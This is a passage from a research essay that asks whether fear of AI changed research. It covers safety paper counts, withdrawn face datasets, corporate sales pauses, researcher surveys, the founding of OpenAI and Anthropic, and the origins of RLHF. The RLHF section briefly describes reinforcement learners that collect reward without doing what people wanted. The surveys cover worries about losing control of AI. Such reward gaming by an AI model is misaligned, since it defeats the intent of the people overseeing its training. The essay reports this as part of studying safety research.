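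The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of AI safety. *How we define AI safety* includes research on bias, explainability, robustness to unusual data and how AI systems work with people, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy. ETO staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then ETO built a program to imitate their judgements across English-language AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312%, but safety was still about 2% of AI research.

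ETO's newer country figures, which cover 2019 to 2024, imply that about 3% of AI articles were about safety. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. ETO also counts 459,932 AI articles of all kinds with a Chinese author, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.8 million AI articles. Safety articles made up about 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones, although Chinese safety research was growing faster.

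For the same six years, the conference count gives a share of 1.9%. The narrower definition accounts for some of the difference, but the two counts also cover different kinds of publication. ETO's total for AI includes nearly 200,000 articles on uses in medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and few of those would appear at a machine learning conference. The conference count leaves out the reports and blog posts in which safety researchers publish much of their work. Readers can't interpret a share of 2%, 3% or 8% without knowing what it is a share of and which years it covers.

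### Withdrawn face datasets

Face recognition is a better test of whether fear reduces research, because many people feared its misuse for surveillance and their objections led to decisions with known dates.

A face recognition program learns from large numbers of photographs, ideally with several of each person. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed more than 130 face datasets compiled over 43 years. Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields' ethical backslide* reports their conclusion that researchers had largely stopped asking for consent as their systems needed more data. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, published in 2016, was an extreme case. It contained 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the internet without their consent. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* reports that the dataset's users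 included military researchers and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii.

In 2019 Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, who were investigating such datasets, and the *Financial Times* drew attention to where the pictures came from and who was using them. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M. Duke University researchers withdrew DukeMTMC, video from eight campus cameras, and a Stanford group withdrew Brainwash, pictures from a café camera. The law had not forced them to do so, and The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020) found few legal barriers to building datasets from pictures taken in public.

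Microsoft said that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". That is hard to believe, because the removal came within days of a critical article, and organisers don't usually delete a dataset when a competition ends. The University of Washington gave a similar reason in 2020 when it stopped distributing MegaFace, another large face dataset, and added that the upkeep was a burden. The reason is clearer in the Duke case, where one of the dataset's creators apologised for breaking the terms of the university's ethics approval by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. But the apology was for breaking a rule about the people filmed, so fear of surveillance was only part of the reason.

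Some datasets changed for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that MIT's Tiny Images team withdrew its dataset after an audit found offensive labels. The team behind ImageNet, which helped start the deep learning boom, judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and planned to remove them. Including these cases in a count of withdrawn or altered datasets would overstate the effect of fears about misuse.

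### What researchers did after the withdrawals

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined whether researchers stopped using two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older dataset that remained available. They collected papers that cited any of the three datasets or versions derived from them. Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which had used the data.

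| Dataset | Papers citing it or a derived version | Papers sampled | Sampled papers that used the data | Uses in sampled papers from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M (withdrawn) | 1,404 | 276 | 179 | 54 |
| DukeMTMC (withdrawn) | 1,393 | 275 | 114 | 73 |
| LFW (still available) | 7,732 | 400 | 152 | not given |

The samples for the two withdrawn datasets cover about a fifth of the papers, so MS-Celeb-1M was probably used around 270 times in 2020 and DukeMTMC around 365 times. Peng and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they could not find every derived version. Only 114 of the sampled papers had ever used DukeMTMC, so the 73 sampled uses in 2020 alone make a collapse in its use unlikely, even if some papers used more than one version.

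Most of this use relied on copies. An earlier post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reported 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) notes that a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a contest at a major vision conference in 2019, the year Microsoft took the original down. Other people had already posted face recognition models trained on the pictures online, so a programmer could benefit from the dataset without downloading it. Peng and colleagues found 21 online collections of such models, only three of which kept the original restriction to non-commercial research.

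The datasets' creators never clearly told people to stop using them, so a researcher who found the official website gone might have thought it was broken. Withdrawing the data had much the same weakness as Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision, because in both cases other people already had what they needed to continue.

The withdrawals may still have had an effect, even though researchers kept using the datasets. Work on some papers published in 2020 must have begun before the withdrawals, and use might have grown faster had the datasets not been withdrawn. Use may also have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with Peng's 21. But the two searches used different methods, and researchers drop old datasets anyway when bigger ones appear.

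The history of the LFW dataset suggests why fear came so late. When its creators released it in 2007, face recognition hardly worked outside the laboratory. By 2010 the best programs could tell whether two of its photographs showed the same person 84.5% of the time, and about a decade later they reached 99.9%. Only 3 of the 38 results on its website from before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. A warning against using the dataset to judge commercial products appeared on the website only in 2019. People became afraid when the technology started to work, which is also when companies had the most reason to invest in it. A simple correlation between fear and the amount of research is therefore almost useless.

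### The sales pauses of 2020

Three large American companies stopped some of their sales of face recognition within days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its system, Rekognition, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

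Fear of misuse, or of being blamed for it, is the obvious explanation for when IBM gave up its facial recognition product, but the technology also had a known fault. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, including IBM's and Microsoft's. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and IBM's misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women. A wrong match can lead police to arrest an innocent person, so the technical failure was part of what people feared. IBM may have given up little, since CNBC reported that the product brought in no significant revenue.

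The announcements were about sales to customers, and none of the three companies promised to stop research. Amazon and Microsoft could still sell the technology to other buyers, and police departments could still buy it from specialists such as NEC and Clearview AI. IBM's position also had limits, since *The Verge* reported in 2023 that the company had signed a contract to build the British government a biometrics system that would include face matching for immigration and police officers. The pauses displaced some sales, but their effect on research is unknown.

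### Surveillance patents and conference sponsors

Computer vision research has contributed more and more to surveillance. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced papers to the patents that later drew on them. It covered more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, with the United States and China far ahead of other countries. Nature Asia reports that in a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

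This is good evidence that decades of worry about surveillance did not keep vision research away from it. It is weaker evidence that the field moved towards surveillance, because the whole field grew enormously over those decades, and a count can rise fivefold while its share of the field stays constant or falls. Data about humans also covers a wide range of work, including programs that help cars avoid pedestrians, and a company may patent an idea it never uses. The comparison also ends too early to measure any effect of the dataset withdrawals or the sales pauses.

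Companies with an interest in surveillance also funded the field by sponsoring conferences. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed the sponsors of three leading vision conferences from 2004 to 2024. After removing universities, publishers and others that did not build the technology, they had 469 companies and research institutes. They checked each one's website, searched the web and consulted six databases of military and surveillance companies. They found military or surveillance ties for 44% of these sponsors, and about 30% of the sponsors with ties did not disclose them publicly.

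That percentage describes the companies, not the research they sponsored. A conglomerate with one defence contract counts the same as a firm that makes only surveillance cameras. A sponsor with such ties may have come to the conference mainly to hire people for its other products. Even so, the figure suggests that if a researcher refuses surveillance work, plenty of companies are willing to pay someone else to do it.

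### What papers say about harm

Before 2020, influential machine learning papers almost never mentioned that the work might do harm. Birhane and colleagues took 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and coded more than 3,500 sentences for the values they expressed. When two people coded the same paper, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Performance was the most common value and appeared in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites the study's 2021 version. One of the 100 papers discussed possible negative effects, and another mentioned that there might be some.

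AI papers had no customary place for discussing such fears, so their absence from a paper doesn't prove that its writers were unconcerned. NeurIPS created a place in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from that year's accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. In about 10% of them, researchers effectively declined to discuss their paper's impact, sometimes writing only "Not applicable". This share was 25% for theory papers and only 2% for applications papers.

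Ashurst and colleagues also counted words, a method they admit is crude. They found synonyms of "negative" in 80% of the statements, though synonyms of "positive" were more frequent. "Privacy" occurred 403 times and "surveillance" 79 times. The 96 statements on computer vision, the field with the most obvious connection to surveillance, averaged 166 words. Those on language processing averaged 223, even excluding the longest, a 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

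In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 statements in random order and sorted their contents by theme, stopping when further statements added little. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, privacy in 19%, interpretability in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%. These themes match the three fears only roughly, but the counts suggest that researchers in 2020 found it easier to write about unfair or intrusive systems than about machines that displace people.

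The requirement changed what researchers wrote, but it probably didn't change many of that year's projects, because the organisers introduced it only months before the deadline, when most of the research was well under way. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, the majority spent less than two hours on their statement, and many saw it as a burden. That may be enough time to notice a risk, but rarely to redesign an experiment. The requirement might have influenced the choice of later projects, but NeurIPS replaced it after one year with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the paper discusses negative effects.

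Completing the checklist can take even less effort. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), a paper comparing human and machine vision, answers "Yes" to the question about positive and negative impacts and justifies this in two sentences, explaining that "no direct path to harmful applications is identified". That may well be true, and one example can't represent thousands of papers. But a reader who counted the "Yes" answers would learn very little about how many researchers had changed their plans.

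Changes in wording can also hide a project's purpose. Kalluri and colleagues found that vision papers often described people as "objects", and Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, says that such obscuring language has become more common. Some of it is ordinary technical vocabulary, since the same program may detect cars, dogs and people. Either way, a title search for "surveillance" will miss some relevant papers.

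### A comparison for face recognition

None of these studies estimates how face recognition research would have developed without the fear. A difference-in-differences study could do so by comparing it with another vision task that is about as hard, uses similar methods and frightens hardly anyone. Landmark recognition is a good candidate because it also involves telling apart thousands of similar-looking things in different light and from different angles, and researchers have used some of the same training methods for both.

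Because the two fields differ in size, the study should compare their rates of growth:

effect = ln(face papers after ÷ face papers before) − ln(landmark papers after ÷ landmark papers before)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose face recognition grew from 1,000 to 1,100 papers a year while landmark recognition grew from 400 to 600. The effect would be ln 1.1 − ln 1.5, or about −0.31. Face recognition would be about 27% below the level it would have reached by growing as fast as landmark recognition (e^−0.31 ≈ 0.73), even though its number of papers rose.

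The main danger is that face recognition had little room left to improve. Accuracy had reached 99.9% on a standard test, so many researchers would have looked for a harder problem even if nobody had objected to face recognition. The comparison task should therefore have been about as close to being solved in 2019, and landmark recognition may not have been. The Covid pandemic shifts the count in the other direction, because masks made faces harder to recognise and led to new papers on the problem. It would be safer to use several comparison tasks, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, and to repeat the calculation without the papers on masks.

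Comparing countries would help show whether the research slowed because of fear or because little room for improvement remained. The campaigns and sales pauses were mostly American and European. If fear slowed the research, the number of papers from American universities should have fallen behind first, while the number from Chinese universities kept growing, or even grew faster as the work moved there. If the problem was close to being solved, researchers in both countries should have lost interest at about the same time.

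Most of the necessary data exist. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, lists papers with their dates, authors and institutions, and ETO's *Documentation* describes labels that identify its computer vision papers. Someone would still have to sort those papers by task, judging by the methods and datasets they used, because a nervous researcher might write "identity verification" instead of "face recognition". The study should begin several years before 2019 to check that the fields had been growing at similar rates. It would also have to resolve conflicting dates. For example, Peng and colleagues say both datasets were withdrawn in April 2019, while *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives 2 June for DukeMTMC.

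The study could follow individual researchers to see whether those who left face recognition moved to landmarks, medical images or safety, or stopped publishing. If many moved to the comparison task, they would inflate its growth and exaggerate the effect, so the study would have to count them separately. Some researchers may instead have joined companies that publish little. The study could detect this using the accuracy tests that the US standards agency NIST runs on face recognition programs, because companies submit programs even when they publish no papers about them.

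## Surveys and interviews with researchers

Counts of papers show what researchers worked on but not why, and the most direct way to find out why is to ask them. Most surveys of AI researchers have asked about beliefs and wishes, such as whether AI poses a serious risk and whether the field should do more safety research. A researcher may say yes to both without ever having dropped or changed a project. Answers about changed projects would be much better evidence that fear had redirected research, but very few surveys have asked for them.

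### Measuring a chilling effect

A chilling effect is the loss of work that people were free to do but avoided because they expected trouble. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, published in *Science*, Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) looked for one among American scientists. They had planned to survey how often scientists avoided research for this reason, but gave up the idea after ten pilot interviews because few people could easily recall a line of work they had decided not to pursue.

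Surveys and interviews about avoided research depend heavily on memory, because a project that a scientist considered but never began or proposed usually leaves no other trace, unlike a rejected application or a half-finished study. Scientists also drop plenty of ideas for ordinary reasons, so a few years later they may have forgotten an idea they dropped over fears about AI, or remember only that it seemed difficult.

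The team turned to long interviews instead, in which Joanna Kempner could explain the question and press for details. In 2002 and 2003 they approached 95 academics at leading American departments, and she interviewed 41 (43%). She began with a well-known controversy in the interviewee's field, then asked whether they or a colleague had ever shied away from a topic to avoid controversy. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but informal pressure affected the group more. Several had chosen to study yeast or mice instead of dogs because they feared animal rights groups.

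In a longer analysis of the same interviews, also titled *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) found that the constraint researchers mentioned most was the mere expectation of punishment. The researchers had learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues. One of them said that Americans rarely studied controlled drinking by alcoholics any more, because people who did had received bad publicity and lost funding, and some had left the field. Scientists in other countries studied it often, so at least some of this work moved abroad.

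These interviews are more useful as a model for studying AI researchers than as evidence about them. Only one of the 41 interviewees was a computer scientist, and the team deliberately chose controversial fields. Most of the fears they recorded were of activists, politicians or colleagues. The clearest exception was a fear of the research itself, from someone who said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen". A survey of AI researchers would need to distinguish fears about the research from fears of other people's reactions, since someone might avoid face recognition either because a police state might misuse it or because students might protest.

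Kempner later collected figures on how scientists responded to a political controversy. In 2003 several members of Congress and a Christian lobby group attacked a list of research grants from the National Institutes of Health, many of them for studies of sex or drug use. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82 of the 157 she had approached, a total given in the ABC News report *'Chilling Effect'* (Cox, 2008). About half of the sample now removed controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Her slides for COSSA (2015), an association of American social science organisations, list condom use and childhood sexual abuse among the topics that people no longer proposed. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* reports that four made more drastic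 career changes: one left academic research, one moved abroad and two took jobs with guaranteed salaries.

Among scientists whose grants politicians had attacked, a quarter dropped a topic and twice as many changed their wording. Counting grant titles would therefore have overestimated how many topics were dropped. A quarter is probably too high for science in general, because these scientists' own grants had been attacked. Most AI researchers have only read about such attacks on others.

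### AI researchers' worries since 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from University College London, which published the first results in 2025. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. The newest write-up, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analyses responses from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. It gives the response rate as 7.6%, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire.

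The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, giving some of them more than one label. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, job loss in 7.1%, alignment and control in 4.0%, "black box" systems in 3.8% and existential risk in 3.4%. Fears about autonomy are harder to rank because they include job loss, loss of control and extinction, and some answers may count under more than one of these.

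O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the low figure for existential risk that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. But their question allowed only one worry, so it didn't measure how many people take the others seriously. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance and fraud is certain could name fraud as the greater worry. AI Impacts found much more concern in October 2023 by asking 2,778 researchers for probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

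Neither result implies that researchers wanted to stop. Only 9% of the London sample thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. They were more divided about speed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% agreed AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreed. Half thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was inevitable, a belief that gives them less reason to stop working on it. This group was more likely than the doubters to name existential risk or alignment as its main worry, but also more likely to favour developing AI as fast as possible.

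Concern can also be common among the people closest to the feared work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the companies, which were pursuing this automation, were less sceptical than the academics that it could lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five prominent people can't represent the whole field, but the interviews show that researchers can believe in a risk and still work at a company that is creating it.

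When researchers want something done about a risk, they tend to prefer precautions to giving up the work. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) concerns a different worry, that AI might come to have experiences of its own. About 250 AI researchers rated each of several proposals on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating was 0.79 for a proposal that developers adopt safeguards now and −0.70 for one that they never build such systems.

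### Weapons, publication and Pentagon money, 2019–2020

Surveys before the boom in language models asked more about what researchers would refuse to do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 (17%) responded.

In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents said AI safety should be prioritised more than it was at the time. The figure was 47% in a similar survey in 2016, but that survey defined safety more narrowly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risk rather than at improving what AI can do. The 2019 definition included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which hardly anyone would oppose, so some of the increase may come from the wording.

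A majority of respondents (59%) also agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing work that might do harm before releasing it. Even so, 84% said that researchers must always share at least a general description of their methods. Only 22% said the same of the trained model, which other people can most easily put to use. Fear of misuse may explain some of that difference, but so may commercial secrecy.

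Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Fewer strongly opposed work on military surveillance tools (20%) or military logistics (6%). Zhang and colleagues asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on such work. Of those who opposed autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to.

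Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found less resistance to military work in general. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies and received 160 responses (4%), two of which gave the report its title, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* Asked how they felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38% of respondents were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative.

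Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended much more on its purpose than on the customer. Each respondent read about one imaginary contract that their employer might bid for. Eighteen of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Very few people in any group considered resigning.

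Aiken and colleagues also asked a less common question, whether concerns about working with the Pentagon had affected past decisions. Seventy-two people answered, and the concerns had most often affected where they worked or which projects they took on. This is direct evidence that some people had changed their work. But 72 answers are too few to estimate reliably how common such changes were, since a share of one in four would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

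CSET later compared this survey with one in which RAND had asked 1,178 software engineers how comfortable they were with military uses of AI. CSET said that RAND's questions measured attitudes and that its own question about willingness measured behaviour. But stated willingness is a prediction about behaviour, and people often predict wrongly. Respondents reported what they had done only when answering the question about past decisions.

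### The gap between concern and changed work

Comparing the three measures shows that AI researchers have rarely been asked whether they changed their work. The table includes two studies from outside AI research because they covered this question.

| Study | Saw a serious risk or possible harm | Wanted more safety work or more caution | Had changed their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues (AI researchers, 2024) | 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits | About 40% opposed the fastest possible development | Not reported |
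| AI Impacts (AI researchers, 2023) | 38–51% gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance | 70% wanted more priority for safety | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues (AI researchers, 2019) | Not reported as a percentage | 68% wanted more priority for safety | Not reported; 31% said they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues (AI professionals, 2020) | Not asked in this form | About 40% would be more willing if the Pentagon committed more strongly to safety | Some of the 72 who answered |
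| Kempner (health researchers under political attack) | Does not apply | Does not apply | About a quarter had dropped topics |
| techUK's figures (British technology workers, 2019) | 28% had seen decisions they thought could do harm | Not given | About 5% had left an employer as a result |

The British figures come from an Ipsos Mori poll of more than 1,000 technology professionals for Doteveryone, a think tank. techUK's *Doteveryone report highlights tech workers ethical awareness* (2019) gives the 28% figure and reports that 18% of that group had left their employer, or about one in twenty of everyone polled. Most respondents were not researchers, and someone who moves from one software company to another may do much the same work there.

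The widest gap is between wanting safety research and doing it. In 2019, 68% of Zhang's respondents wanted more priority for safety, but only 15% called themselves "very familiar" with it, an answer meant for people who had worked on it. The count of that year's conference papers, which used a narrower definition, found very few on safety. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the head of the AI Impacts survey, says researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but the actual figure was 70%. Researchers who want the field to do more may still work on other subjects themselves, as when a doctoral student chooses a topic her supervisor has money for.

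Saying one would resign is also much weaker evidence than resigning. Very few of the Google employees who protested against Project Maven left the company. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google gave way before most of them had to decide, and the project did not quite amount to building an autonomous weapon. But it suggests that the 31% figure better reflects how many would like to resign than how many actually would.

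### Who is missing from the surveys

Most people ignore these surveys, and those who reply may be unusually worried or unusually keen. If a fraction *r* of the people invited respond, and a fraction *p* of them say yes, then the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from

r × p to r × p + (1 − r)

For Zhang's question about safety, *r* is about 0.17 and *p* is 0.68, so the true share could be as low as 12% or as high as 94%, though neither extreme is likely. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that respondents were more often academics and had somewhat less influential publication records. This suggests that the two groups had fairly similar careers, but it does not show whether they had similar opinions. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that did not mention defence, and it made no discernible difference to the response rate.

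Some experts choose not to answer surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond because she generally ignores strangers' requests for more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply.

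Respondents may also give the answer they think reflects well on them. Nearly all of Aiken's respondents agreed that they regularly thought about the consequences of the technology they worked on, but only 31% knew, more than half the time, who was funding their projects. Kempner's interviewees were probably more tempted to play down their caution, since scientists like to think of themselves as fearless. Of the 41 people she interviewed, 28 agreed that scientists must report the truth whatever its implications, and 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what they study, so at least ten held both views.

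One way to reduce this problem is a list experiment. Half the respondents see four ordinary reasons for dropping a project, such as lack of money, and report only how many have ever applied to them. The other half see the same four reasons plus "I was afraid of how people would use it". Nobody reveals which reasons apply, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share who acted on that fear:

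share = average with the extra reason − average without it

If the averages were 1.9 and 1.7, the share would be 20%. But the method needs a great many respondents. Even with 4,000, the margin of error would be around six percentage points if answers typically varied by about one reason either side of the average.

However its questions are worded, a survey misses people who were not invited. The London team invited people who had posted papers since 2020, which would exclude a researcher who gave up AI in 2018 out of fear. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers leave because they are afraid, and 90 of the 900 who remain change a project for the same reason. A perfect survey of those who remain would find that fear had affected 10%, when the true figure for the original group was 19%. To include those who left, a survey would have to start from an old list, such as everyone who published at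 a conference in 2015, and track down those who had stopped. It would still miss students who were put off before they published anything.

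## Decisions of AI laboratories, 2015 to 2026

A handful of companies decide which of the most advanced AI systems get built and who may use them. The founders of two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were worried about AI from the start and saw that worry as a reason to build it themselves. Both companies later held back some systems, though usually after building them.

### Fear as a reason to build

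On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". That December he and Musk became co-chairs of a new non-profit laboratory, OpenAI.

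These emails became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI, and they broadly match what the founders said at the time. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both autonomy and misuse. In private, Musk worried more about who would win. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". His worry, like the American campaign against Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1983, came partly from fear of a rival.

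The 2015 launch announcement on OpenAI's website now says that AI should be as widely distributed "as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reprinted the text on the day of the launch, both give the original wording as "as is possible safely". The removal of "safely", the only word that limited the promise, may have been just a stylistic edit, but a historian who relied on the current version would underestimate how cautious the founders had sounded.

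Critics object that talk of safety also helped these companies hire people and raise money. OpenAI's founders said so themselves. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He had also thought the planned $100 million sounded hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and wanted to announce $1 billion, which OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk gave less than $45 million, while other donors gave over $90 million.

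OpenAI's recruitment pitch may have been sincere, and it seems to have persuaded people who had better-paid options. Its first researchers earned $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator's companies, and one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. He may have expected OpenAI to make him rich eventually, or liked his future colleagues. But in 2015 the laboratory was a non-profit with no product, so at least some of its staff probably believed in its purpose.

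Without that purpose, most of them would have done AI research elsewhere, so at first OpenAI did more to move researchers between employers than to increase their number. It had a larger effect once it began to spend heavily on language models. That required far more money than donors had given, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the subsidiary was meant to help OpenAI scale up its research, and that in October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

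Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI. Anthropic (2021) described the company as an "AI safety and research company" when announcing its first $124 million in funding. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had long funded research on the dangers of AI, led the investment. Fear of those dangers clearly helped raise the money. Anthropic said its second round, of $580 million, would pay for infrastructure to study the safety of large models, but the same infrastructure is also used to train them.

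Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about powerful AI would build it. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers limited to small models would study the wrong systems. Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because its research might speed up development of the technology it feared. It said that it therefore generally did not publish work on making models more capable.

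People disagree about how far Anthropic meant to hold back. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and broke with this by releasing Claude 3 Opus in 2024. That date is slightly too early. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 and OpenAI's year-old GPT-4 scored 126.2, a difference too small to matter. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a clear record in June 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic was often in the lead.

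### Training from human feedback

One of the techniques that made chatbots popular came partly out of safety research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the difficulty of defining rewards, a problem Wiener would have recognised. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Someone has to define that reward, and the program may find a way to collect it without doing what anybody wanted. For some tasks, such as scrambling an egg, people can easily recognise a good result but would find it hard to write a formula for one.

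The researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, therefore let people judge. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each moment of a clip a score. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with this probability:

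P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores slightly if the person preferred the first clip and more strongly if not. Meanwhile, the robot's own network trains with the reward model's scores as its reward, and the person compares new clips of the robot's behaviour. These new comparisons help stop the robot from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

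The method needed little human work. The contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison, and 700 comparisons were enough for a simulated robot to learn most of a standard task. With about an hour of feedback, a robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) cited recent concern that AI systems might pursue aims that conflict with human values as one reason for training them on human preferences. It also gave a technical reason, that the method would greatly widen the uses of reinforcement learning, and credited researchers who had trained programs on human preferences since at least 2011, in much simpler settings. Fear of AI autonomy probably brought this work forward and drew good researchers to it, but someone would very likely have developed the method without it.

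Applying the method to language took several years. A first attempt in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher interested in safety, started a larger team, which got the method working on language models in 2019. People now compared two answers to the same request instead of two video clips. OpenAI then used the method on its commercial models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable connections, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

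### Did safety research speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on the 2017 paper, argued in an early 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that any speed-up from this work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had been small. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Commenters objected at length.

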